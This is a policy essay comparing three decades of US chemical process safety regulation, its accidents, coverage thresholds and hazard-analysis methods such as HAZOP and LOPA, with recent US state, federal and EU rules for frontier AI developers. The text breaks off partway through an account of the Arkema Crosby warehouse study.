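# Chemical process safety reporting and investigation as a comparison for AI

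## The chemical safety rules and the AI laws set beside them

Chemical process safety deals with large, sudden releases of toxic, flammable or explosive material from plants, tanks and pipes. Ordinary workplace accidents, mostly falls, burns and machinery injuries, usually hurt one person, but a single process failure can kill a whole shift of workers or people living nearby. Such failures are rare at any one site, so a plant can run for years with a serious flaw and a clean injury record. Since the 1990s, United States law has required the operators of the more dangerous plants to study what could go wrong, file a summary of the results with the government and report serious accidents. An independent federal board investigates some of the worst accidents.

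The European Union, California and New York have recently passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The duties in these laws look similar to those in the chemical rules. A large developer must write a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models, and it must report certain serious incidents to a public authority. The chemical rules have been in use for about three decades, long enough to show where such duties work and where operators and regulators neglect them.

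### Three accidents and the law of 1990

On the night of 2–3 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. The contents heated up, a relief valve opened, and gas drifted over the crowded settlements next to the plant. Managers had switched off the refrigeration that kept the tank cool. The flare meant to burn escaping gas was out of service, and the scrubber meant to neutralise it could not handle the volume. Official counts put early deaths at about 3,800, and estimates that include later deaths exceed 15,000. The company blamed sabotage by an employee; others who studied the disaster blamed careless pipe-washing and a run-down plant.

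Union Carbide made the same chemical at Institute, West Virginia. On 11 August 1985 a tank there overheated and released a cloud of aldicarb oxime, another pesticide ingredient. Nobody died, but about 135 people went to hospital. The accident made it much harder to argue that Bhopal could only have happened in India. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which gave neighbours and fire services information about the chemicals on a site but did not require operators to run their processes more safely.

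The third accident was at Phillips Petroleum's plastics complex in Pasadena, Texas. On 23 October 1989, a crew was clearing a blockage in a polyethylene reactor when a valve opened that should have stayed shut. Tens of thousands of pounds of flammable gas escaped and ignited within about two minutes. The explosion killed 23 workers and injured well over a hundred. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that writes and enforces workplace safety rules, then had no standard for managing a hazardous process as a whole.

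Congress responded with the Clean Air Act Amendments, which President George H. W. Bush signed in November 1990. The amendments required OSHA to issue a standard to protect workers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write a rule to protect everyone else. They also set up the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), modeled on the board that investigates air crashes, and included a general duty clause, which obliges a site to guard against known hazards whether or not a specific rule covers them.

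The chemical safety system took years to put in place. OSHA had drafted its Process Safety Management (PSM) standard before the law passed and finished it in 1992. The EPA did not issue its Risk Management Program (RMP) rule until 1996, and plants did not have to file their first plans until 1999. The CSB had been established by law but did not start work until Congress funded it in 1998. This delay is relevant to anyone drafting AI rules, because almost ten years passed between the Pasadena explosion and the first filed plan in an industry whose basic chemistry was not changing much.

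### What OSHA, the EPA and the CSB each do

| | Whom it protects | What it requires | Can it punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSM standard (OSHA, 1992) | Workers at the plant | A process hazard analysis, written procedures, training, equipment upkeep, investigation of incidents | Yes, with citations and fines |
| RMP rule (EPA, 1996) | People and the environment outside the fence | An assessment of possible releases, a prevention programme, emergency planning, a filed plan | Yes, with orders and penalties |
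| CSB (working since 1998) | Workers and the public | A report of any serious release, and evidence for its investigators | No, it can only recommend |

The system centres on the process hazard analysis in the first row, a structured team study of what could go wrong in a process, what would follow and which safeguards are in place. The full study stays at the plant. Under its own rule, the EPA receives only a summary of it, in the risk management plan.

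OSHA's standard (29 CFR 1910.119) and the EPA's rule (40 CFR Part 68) both apply when a site holds more than a set amount of a listed chemical, and many plants fall under both. The EPA based the prevention requirements for its more hazardous sites largely on OSHA's, so an operator can often use the same engineering work to comply with both. OSHA inspectors check whether the people on the site are safe, while the EPA looks at how far a toxic cloud would travel and who lives within that distance.

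The RMP rule has also changed repeatedly. According to the EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule*, the agency added requirements on prevention, response and public disclosure in 2017, most of which never took effect. It rescinded or modified some of them in 2019 and restored many in 2024. On 13 February 2026 it proposed to loosen the rule again. One of its stated aims is to remove burdens on plants where no specific data show that the current rule has reduced or would reduce accidental releases. That test is hard to meet for any rule meant to prevent rare events, and it would be even harder for a regulator of frontier AI to meet.

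Unlike OSHA and the EPA, the CSB issues no fines or citations. By its own account, Congress made it non-regulatory and independent of other agencies so that it could investigate a release whether or not anyone had broken a rule. It sends recommendations to companies, trade associations, standard-setting bodies, unions and regulators, so it can tell OSHA or the EPA that their rules fell short. Since 1998 it has deployed to roughly 180 incidents and made more than 1,000 recommendations.

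### The AI laws in force or about to start

Legislators wrote the AI laws in response to forecasts of harm, without a prior AI disaster on the scale of Bhopal, and they settled for what the industry would tolerate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine bills and frameworks as they stood in June 2026. It found that the most burdensome state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. All nine texts included four duties: to write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess a model's risks and reduce them. The texts differed much more on which models to cover and which harms to count.

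California was the first state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a much stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers who train models using more than a set amount of computation, and it places heavier duties on those with large revenues. Developers must report what the law calls critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services. The state attorney general can sue for penalties.

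California has since added to SB 53 but has not yet made outside checks compulsory. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two newer statutes. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors whom developers may hire, and AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit. An executive order of 18 September 2026 then told state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting. Two months later the state published its next steps, which *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents as a path to mandatory safety standards and oversight. These steps are not binding until the state turns them into law.

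Two versions of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are in circulation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to change the text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) identifies Senate Bill 8828 as the agreed amendment, which brings the act close to California's. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, printed as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the December article with a new one and moves the start date to 1 January 2027. Descriptions of the act from before the spring of 2026 are therefore unreliable. For example, an earlier version picked out models by their training cost, a test that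 the final text drops.

The amended act covers frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. As in California, most of the duties apply only to large developers. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large ones. A smaller company that fails to report an incident therefore breaks the law without facing the act's fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one.

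Reports in New York go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives the office's name as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. In November 2026, the office began registering large developers, and the attorney general, who brings the cases, announced an enforcement unit.

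Illinois has passed a third state law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). It resembles the California and New York laws, with the large exception that it requires third-party evaluation. CSIS found that California and New York dropped that requirement from their bills before the final text and only ask developers to disclose what outside evaluation they used.

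The European Union's AI Act dates from June 2024 and applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, including American companies. Its duties for such models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine their providers took effect a year later. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

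The Act states those duties broadly, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the detail. The Act binds companies whether or not they sign the Code. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that declines, as Meta did, has to show this another way. The European rules also cover more kinds of harm than the American state laws do, including damage to critical infrastructure, fundamental rights and the environment.

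### Federal pledges and federal bills

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their models before release. The order does not bind developers. The testing is mainly the responsibility of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that has evaluation agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The framework may not be fully voluntary in practice. According to CSIS, the government used export controls on 12 June to cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

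A second set of promises followed in September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. In December they agreed on dates for it (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledges remain voluntary, whereas a chemical plant that missed a comparable date under the RMP rule would face a penalty.

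Three proposals in Congress would replace pledges with law. The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026 with Democratic and Republican cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925 and describes duties that increase with the developer's size. That version would have displaced the state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since proposed a revised FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte's name on it, that would leave stronger state laws in force.

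*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires government approval before a developer can release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold models to federal safety standards. FRONTIER has no binding federal standards and, like MONITOR, relies on independent verification organisations for testing. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

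None of the three is close to passage. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after enactment. That would be quick compared with the 1990 amendments, but Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is progressing so fast.

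As written, the AI laws share several features with the chemical rules, including a written account of the hazards and a duty to report the worst events. But California, New York and the European Union have each assigned those reports to a government office, and none has created an independent investigator like the CSB. Which other duties does a chemical plant have that a frontier developer lacks, and which are worth having?

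## Deciding which plants and which AI developers are covered

The PSM standard and the RMP rule begin to apply when the amount of a listed chemical reaches its threshold quantity. An operator can use delivery records to check whether it has reached that amount, without studying any hazards first. The AI laws work similarly, but their thresholds are based on computation instead of pounds.

### The two lists

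OSHA's list names 137 toxic and reactive chemicals. The eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the government's online edition of the PSM standard, gives thresholds ranging from 100 pounds for the most poisonous gases to 15,000 pounds for methyl chloride. A separate provision covers flammable gases, and liquids that give off ignitable vapour below 100°F, without naming each one. It applies once a site has 10,000 pounds in one place.

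The EPA (1994) listed 77 toxic substances, with thresholds from 500 to 20,000 pounds, and 63 flammable ones, each with a threshold of 10,000 pounds. It also listed explosives but later dropped them. The eCFR tables still list 77 toxic and 63 flammable substances, although the Clean Air Act requires the agency to review the list at least every five years.

| Chemical | PSM threshold (pounds) | RMP threshold (pounds) |
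|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | 100 | 500 |
| Methyl isocyanate | 250 | 10,000 |
| Chlorine | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Formaldehyde solution | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chloroform | Not listed | 20,000 |

Where the thresholds differ, the EPA's is usually higher than OSHA's. This fits the agencies' roles, since a small leak can kill the nearby workers OSHA protects, but it takes a larger one to reach the neighbours the EPA protects. The tank that leaked at Bhopal held roughly 350 times OSHA's present threshold for methyl isocyanate and nine times the EPA's.

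Suppose a site keeps 2,000 pounds of chlorine, about what a standard "ton container" used in water treatment holds. This is above OSHA's PSM threshold of 1,500 pounds but below the EPA's threshold of 2,500. The operator must carry out a process hazard analysis, write procedures, train staff and investigate incidents, but does not have to file a risk management plan with the EPA. If the operator connects a second full container, the process holds 4,000 pounds and both rules apply. Splitting the stock between neighbouring tanks would not help, because OSHA treats vessels close enough to be involved in the same release as a single process. By contrast, a site with 25,000 pounds of chloroform must file a plan with the EPA, but the PSM standard does not apply to it.

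Above the EPA's threshold, the duties vary with the danger to the public. The RMP rule has three levels, called Programs, and an operator works out the level separately for each process. The tests are in the eCFR's *Applicability*:

- **Program 1** has the lightest duties. The worst possible release must not be able to reach any place where the public might be, the process must have had no release in the past five years that caused death, injury or environmental clean-up outside the fence, and the operator must have coordinated its emergency procedures with local responders.
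- **Program 3** has the heaviest. It applies to processes that fail the Program 1 test and either fall under the PSM standard or belong to one of ten listed industries, such as oil refining and pesticide manufacture.
- **Program 2** takes everything else. The EPA calls it the default level.

Years of amendments have left outdated cross-references in this text. The paragraphs on Programs 2 and 3 still refer to paragraphs (g) and (i) for the earlier tests, but those paragraphs now contain compliance deadlines, and the Program 1 test has moved to (j). Rules that sort AI developers into tiers will probably have similar problems after a few rounds of changes.

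Both rules also have exemptions that have little to do with danger. In 1999, Congress exempted flammable fuels from the RMP rule when a site burns them itself or sells them at retail, so a tank of propane used as fuel can be exempt while an identical tank used as chemical feedstock is not. The PSM standard exempts flammable liquids in atmospheric tanks (those built for little or no internal pressure) if the liquid stays below its boiling point without refrigeration. The CSB has objected to this exemption since a July 2001 accident at Motiva's Delaware City refinery. Motiva had treated the tank involved as exempt, and the board concluded that ordinary process safety practices could have prevented the accident.

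### Hazards the lists miss

Lists work best for chemicals that are dangerous in themselves, such as chlorine, which is poisonous. Many other substances become dangerous only when someone heats them, seals them in a vessel or mixes them with an incompatible chemical. Chemists call these dangers reactive hazards, and they depend on the process as much as on the substance.

The CSB's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) identified 167 serious reactive chemical incidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that neither rule covered. The true number was probably higher, since the board described its data as limited and found no single source that recorded such incidents properly.

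OSHA had taken its reactive chemicals from a 1975 list by the National Fire Protection Association, which rated only 325 substances for instability to warn firefighters. About 60 percent of the incidents in the study involved chemicals that the association had either not rated or rated as no special hazard. The EPA listed no chemicals for their reactivity because it could not find a property that reliably identified the dangerous ones. Published literature had already documented the hazard in over 90 percent of the cases, the board found, but neither rule required those operators to look for it.

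The board concluded that no list of individual chemicals could solve the problem. It urged OSHA to consider other tests for coverage, such as the heat a reaction gives off, a record of past incidents or the potential for catastrophe. Neither agency has made the change. Since 2002 the board has investigated 15 more incidents involving reactive chemicals outside both rules. These incidents killed 31 people, almost half of them in the 2013 explosion at West Fertilizer in Texas.

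The most recent of the 15 involved sugar and happened on 12 November 2024, when a reactor exploded at a Givaudan plant in Louisville, Kentucky, that made caramel colouring. The CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) reports that a vent valve failed in the closed position while a batch was cooking. Heat and carbon dioxide built up, which made the sugar decompose faster and release more of both. Eighteen minutes later the vessel burst at more than three times its maximum working pressure. The emergency relief system worked as designed but would have needed to be four times larger to prevent this. The blast brought down a control room 40 feet away, killing two of the six people inside, and the reactor's 2,000-pound shell came to rest against a house.

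Neither rule covered the caramel process. The EPA's rule had once applied to other parts of the plant, which stored ammonia solution, but in 2007 the operator cut its stock below the threshold and left the programme. OSHA's own guidance suggests such reductions, and they make sense for ammonia because they limit the size of a possible release, but this one did not address the hazard from the sugar. Five years after leaving the programme, the company built the control room next to the reactors without studying whether that was a safe place for it.

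The CSB argues that coverage would have given the plant's staff a much better chance of finding the hazard. This is plausible but uncertain, because the safety data sheets for the sugar did not mention the reaction, and a study team can miss a hazard that nobody has told it about. However, the plant had learned in 2012 that one of its other caramel products could react dangerously, and it then lost that knowledge. It had its own process safety policies but had made nobody responsible for them. A legal duty to keep such information on file might have helped more than another study.

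In May 2026 a GKN Aerospace plant in Garden Grove, California, came close to a much larger disaster. The plant makes aircraft windows from methyl methacrylate, a liquid that can harden into plastic, giving off heat. A valve in a storage tank's cooling system failed, the tank heated up, and the thickening liquid blocked the valves that responders hoped to use to inject a neutralising agent. More than 50,000 people had to leave their homes, according to CalMatters (2026), a California news organisation. The tank then cracked just enough to relieve the pressure. Officials declared the danger over on 26 May, five days after the tank began to leak.

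Methyl methacrylate is not on the EPA's list or California's parallel one. The company had given the county a chemical inventory but had no risk management plan. It is less clear whether the PSM standard applied, and California's workplace safety agency did not answer when CalMatters asked. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *There's no longer a risk of explosion* put the tank's contents at 6,000 to 7,000 gallons, or roughly 50,000 pounds, five times OSHA's threshold for flammable liquids. But methyl methacrylate boils at about 213°F, so it stays liquid in an ordinary tank without refrigeration. It is cooled to stop it from reacting. If the tank was atmospheric, it may have been exempt from the standard under a provision written for stored fuels and solvents, which pose a quite different hazard.

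Other plants are in the same position. A second CalMatters (2026) article found 14 sites in California that stored the chemical in 2024, four of them in amounts similar to GKN's or larger. In August, *Garden Grove business plans to resume operations after tank hazmat scare* (Replogle, 2026) reported that GKN planned to reopen under a court-approved safety plan with an independent monitor. GKN will therefore have closer supervision than most listed plants, but only because its tank nearly exploded. On the day the Orange County emergency ended, a tank of another unlisted chemical ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people.

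### The general duty clauses

Congress supplemented the lists with a general duty clause in 1990. Its forerunner, in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, requires every employer to keep its workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To win a case under the 1970 clause, OSHA must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it.

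The 1990 clause, in the Clean Air Act, also protects people outside the plant. It applies to anyone who handles or stores any quantity of a listed substance or any other "extremely hazardous" one. The operator must identify the hazards of a release, design and maintain a safe facility, and limit the harm from a release if one happens. The site with 2,000 pounds of chlorine therefore owes the EPA a duty of care even though it files no plan. The Act does not define "extremely hazardous", so it is debatable whether the clause covers methyl methacrylate, and much more debatable whether it covers sugar.

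Both agencies can enforce these clauses without a specific rule. The EPA can inspect a site, order changes and seek penalties of more than $100,000 a day. It has sometimes done so before any accident, for example against cold stores whose refrigeration systems held less than 10,000 pounds of ammonia. Those cases are easier because the refrigeration industry publishes detailed safety standards, so an inspector can point to what a competent operator would have done. Where an industry has no such standards, as with caramel colouring, the agency has to prove without them that the hazard was known and that a remedy existed.

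OSHA and its state counterparts mostly use their clause after someone has been hurt. The CSB considers this approach "not proactive" and poorly suited to preventing accidents. The Louisville case supports that view. Kentucky cited the plant under its version of the clause after an explosion killed two people and caused an estimated $40 million in property damage. The penalties came to $7,000, which would not persuade a company to pay for a larger relief system.

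### The thresholds in the AI laws

AI laws set their thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold in California's SB 53 is 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning.

| Law or bill | Where it starts | Heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) and RAISE (New York) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developer's annual revenue above $500 million |
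| EU AI Act | 10²³ operations, for documentation and copyright duties | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the regulator |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years; a top tier at $5 billion and $10 billion |

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers in the lowest tier would have to produce transparency and incident reports. Those in the middle tier would also have to publish a safety framework, register and undergo a yearly audit. Those in the top tier, perhaps five companies, would have to do all of this and hire a licensed outside verifier.

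Very few models exceed these thresholds. CSIS reported that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The count relies on outside estimates because developers seldom publish their training compute, so it may omit models that exceed a threshold. The amount of a chemical at a plant is easier to verify, because inspectors can check tank gauges and supplier invoices.

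The chemical rules have no equivalent of the revenue tests. A family firm with 1,500 pounds of chlorine has the same PSM duties as a multinational. A legislature can fairly consider revenue because it indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A well-funded laboratory with no products to sell could train a model using far more than 10²⁶ operations and still have only the lighter duties in California. The FRONTIER Act's spending test only partly closes this gap, because a developer would also need some revenue to reach the middle tier.

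### Whether compute tracks danger as well as pounds do

For a given toxic chemical, quantity is a good measure of how much harm a release could do. The lists also adjust the threshold for the substance, so it is 100 pounds for phosgene and 10,000 pounds for ammonia. A compute threshold makes no such adjustment, so it treats a model trained mainly on biology the same as one trained mainly on legal documents if training them took the same number of operations.

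Compute thresholds also go out of date. A pound of chlorine is as poisonous as it was in 1992, but better training methods let developers get more capability from the same number of operations. Developers can also distil a large model, which means training a small one on its output. An earlier version of New York's act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million to make. CSIS suggests this was probably because of concern about R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Legislators removed the provision, which would in any case have missed small, powerful models made in other ways.

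The difference matters most when a company tries to stay below the threshold. A plant that cuts its chlorine from 2,000 pounds to 1,400 is no longer covered by the PSM standard, but it also has less chlorine to release. If a developer finds a way to reach the same capability with slightly under 10²⁶ operations, the law no longer covers it, even though the danger is just as great.

Governor Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047. He warned that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he later signed, also relies on size. The reactive-chemicals study supports his objection. What a model can do in practice depends on the tools its users connect it to, the safeguards around it and who has access, much as the danger of sugar depends on the vessel and the temperature.

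Compute is therefore a worse measure of danger than pounds of a listed toxic chemical. It is more like pounds of a reactive chemical, where the quantity matters but the conditions can matter more. Compute still has a practical advantage that is hard to replace, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it. If a law applied only to models with proven dangerous capabilities, developers could avoid its duties by not testing.

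The EU has the most sensible answer so far. It presumes that models above its 10²⁵ threshold pose a systemic risk, but developers can contest this, and the regulator can also designate smaller models that it considers a systemic risk. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general propose covering smaller developers, subject to a new vote of the legislature, but the final law left this out. Most of the texts that CSIS compared allow the threshold to be changed, but the EPA's experience suggests that such powers may go unused. The EPA has been able to add chemicals to its list for three decades, and the list is still the same length.

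### A general duty for AI developers

The American state laws have no equivalent of the general duty clauses. SB 1047 came close, since it would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The EU's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is broad enough to resemble one, but it applies only to models that exceed the threshold or that the regulator designates.

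The failures of the lists are an argument for a general duty, which would cover a biological model too small to meet any compute threshold and would not need amending each time training methods improved. It would also place the burden on the company, which knows far more about its model than a regulator does. Proving that a hazard was recognized is often hard for an obscure chemical reaction, but it should be easier for AI because the large developers have published safety frameworks that name the hazards they worry about, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

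The case against it is that nobody can say with much confidence what a developer must do to comply. An ammonia inspector can use an industry standard to check whether a required valve is missing. AI developers have no settled standard of that kind, and they disagree about which safeguards work. A court would have to decide after the fact what had been feasible, and small companies might spend heavily on lawyers or abandon harmless projects. Companies might also write vaguer safety frameworks to avoid creating evidence against themselves.

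These objections rule out a general duty as a replacement for thresholds. They are weaker against a narrow duty that covers a short list of catastrophic harms and supplements the specific rules, as the chemical clauses do. To be useful before an accident, the duty would need a regulator that can inspect a developer and order changes, guidance on which precautions the regulator expects, and penalties well above Kentucky's $7,000.

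## Carrying out the hazard analysis

Once a process exceeds its PSM threshold, the operator must carry out a process hazard analysis. The standard sets rules for who takes part, which questions they answer and what the company does with the findings, but it largely lets the operator choose the technique. The AI laws also require a risk assessment, but they give much less detail on how a developer should carry it out.

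### What the PSM standard requires

The operator starts by collecting written information about the chemicals, the technology and the equipment. According to the eCFR text, the information must include what would happen if someone accidentally mixed the wrong materials, the safe limits for temperature and pressure, and the basis for the relief system's design.

A team then studies the process using one or more of six named methods, or an equivalent. The simplest is the What-If study, in which the team asks open questions, such as what happens if a pump stops. With a checklist, the team checks the plant for known problems, and a third method combines the two. Failure mode and effects analysis lists the ways each component can fail and traces the results. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a hazard and operability study,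 or HAZOP, the team applies a fixed set of guide words to each part of the process.

The team must have expertise in engineering and process operations. At least one member must be an employee with experience of the specific process, and one must know the hazard analysis method being used. No member has to come from outside the company. The employer must also consult workers and their representatives about the analysis and give them access to the results.

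Whatever the method, the team has to cover:

- the hazards of the process, and any earlier incident that could have been catastrophic;
- the controls on those hazards, how they work together and what happens if they fail;
- the position of buildings and equipment;
- human factors, such as an alarm that operators are likely to misread;
- the range of effects that a failure of the controls could have on workers.

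The employer must then resolve the team's recommendations "in a timely manner", record how it did so, write a schedule for the work and tell affected employees about it. OSHA lets an employer reject a recommendation if the employer documents a good reason. The standard sets no deadline in days or months, so recommendations can remain unresolved for a long time.

At least every five years, a team with the same mix of skills must update the study and confirm that it still matches the process. The EPA's rule has the same cycle and, according to FindLaw's copy, accepts an update done for OSHA. The employer must keep every version for the life of the process. When the standard was new, OSHA gave existing plants until May 1997 to finish their first studies, with a quarter due by May 1994. It told employers to prioritize the studies by factors such as the extent of the hazards and the number of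 workers at risk.

Between these updates, the employer has a separate duty called management of change. Before altering the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last, which procedures need rewriting and who has to authorise it. The employer must also train affected workers in the change before the process restarts. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", meaning a part that meets the original design specification. For example, an employer can replace a worn valve with an identical one without a review, but not with one made of a different material.

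New plants and significantly modified ones also need a safety review before start-up. For a new plant, the reviewers must confirm that the team has done its hazard analysis and that the employer has dealt with the recommendations before any hazardous chemical enters the process.

### A HAZOP on a reactor's cooling line

Engineers at the British company ICI developed HAZOP in the 1960s, and it is now a standard method in the industry. The team divides the plant into short sections and states what each one is supposed to do. It then combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with properties such as flow and temperature to identify ways each section could depart from its intended operation. For each departure, the team asks what could cause it, what the consequences would be and which safeguards exist.

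Take a reactor in which operators slowly feed one ingredient into another. The reaction gives off heat, and cold water running through a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. A temperature controller opens and closes a valve on the water line. The section under study is that line, and its purpose is to supply enough cold water to hold the batch at a set temperature.

| Guide word | Departure | Possible cause | What could follow | Existing safeguards |
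|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No water flows | The controller fails and shuts the valve | The batch overheats, the reaction speeds up and the vessel bursts | Temperature alarm and operator; relief valve |
| Less | Too little water flows | Dirt blocks a filter | The same, but more slowly | The same |
| More | Too much water flows | The valve sticks open | The reaction stalls, unreacted feed builds up and then reacts all at once | None |
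| Reverse | Water flows backwards | Supply pressure drops | Warm water from the jacket enters the supply to other equipment | One-way valve |
| As well as | Something else is in the water | The jacket wall corrodes through | Chemicals leak into the water system, or water enters the batch | Periodic inspection |
| Other than | The wrong fluid flows | A crew connects a steam hose | The jacket heats the batch | Labels on the connections |

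The "more" row shows why a team works through every guide word. An open discussion might never cover extra cooling, because most people would expect it to be safe. Here the team finds a hazard with no safeguard, so it would recommend adding one, perhaps a low-temperature alarm that prompts the operator to stop the feed.

A real study covers hundreds of such sections and can take a team weeks. The guide words make the search more thorough, but the answers depend on the team's own knowledge. If nobody on the team knows that the ingredients react violently with water, the "as well as" row will look much less serious than it is.

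### Calculating the layers of protection

A HAZOP lists scenarios but doesn't show whether the safeguards against each one are good enough. Many companies therefore run a layer-of-protection analysis, or LOPA, on the worst scenarios. The team estimates how often the first failure happens and multiplies this by the chance that each safeguard fails when needed.

Suppose the cooling control fails once in 10 years. The operator fails to respond correctly to the alarm 1 time in 10, and the relief valve fails 1 time in 100. The expected frequency of a burst vessel is then:

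0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year, or once in 10,000 years.

An accident rate of once in 10,000 years for one reactor means an accident about every ten years across a thousand similar reactors, and companies often set stricter targets for events that could kill. If the target is once in 100,000 years, the design falls short by a factor of ten. The company could close the gap with an automatic device that stops the feed when the batch gets too hot, if the device fails no more than 1 time in 10. It could also try to make the cooling control fail less often.

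| | Estimate | Resulting accident frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling control fails | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years |
| Operator does not respond | 1 time in 10 | Once in 100 years |
| Relief valve fails | 1 time in 100 | Once in 10,000 years |
| New feed shut-off fails | 1 time in 10 | Once in 100,000 years |

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. The CSB's *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby* (2018) explains that industry guidance lets a team count a safeguard only if it would stop the accident when it works, does not depend on the first failure or on another safeguard, and can be checked in some way. If the alarm in the example used the same sensor as the cooling controller, a faulty sensor would both cause the loss of cooling and keep the alarm silent. If the team therefore cannot count the operator as a safeguard, the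 original design has an accident frequency of once in 1,000 years, which is 100 times the target.

The PSM standard requires only a qualitative evaluation of the possible effects on workers, not this arithmetic, and it sets no target frequency.

### How the flood at Crosby defeated the safeguards

Arkema's plant in Crosby, Texas, near Houston, made organic peroxides, which manufacturers use to make plastics. These compounds slowly break down and give off heat. Above a certain temperature the breakdown accelerates until the material catches fire, so Arkema kept the most sensitive products in seven refrigerated warehouses. The company did not think the PSM standard covered these buildings but applied its PSM programme to them anyway.

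In November 2013, a team of five carried out a structured What-If study of the warehouses. A manager led the team, which included a safety engineer, a process engineer and two operators, one of whom had worked in the cold storage buildings. In composition, this was the kind of team the standard calls for. The team identified three ways to lose cooling: a compressor failure, a refrigerant leak and a power cut.

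The team expected several power cuts in ten years and judged that a long one could cause a fire and lasting injuries. Without safeguards, this risk was intolerable under company policy. The team gave two credits for emergency generators, one for a liquid nitrogen system that could provide backup cooling, and one for the ability to move the products to another building or into refrigerated trailers. The four credits reduced the risk to a tolerable level, so the team recommended nothing more.

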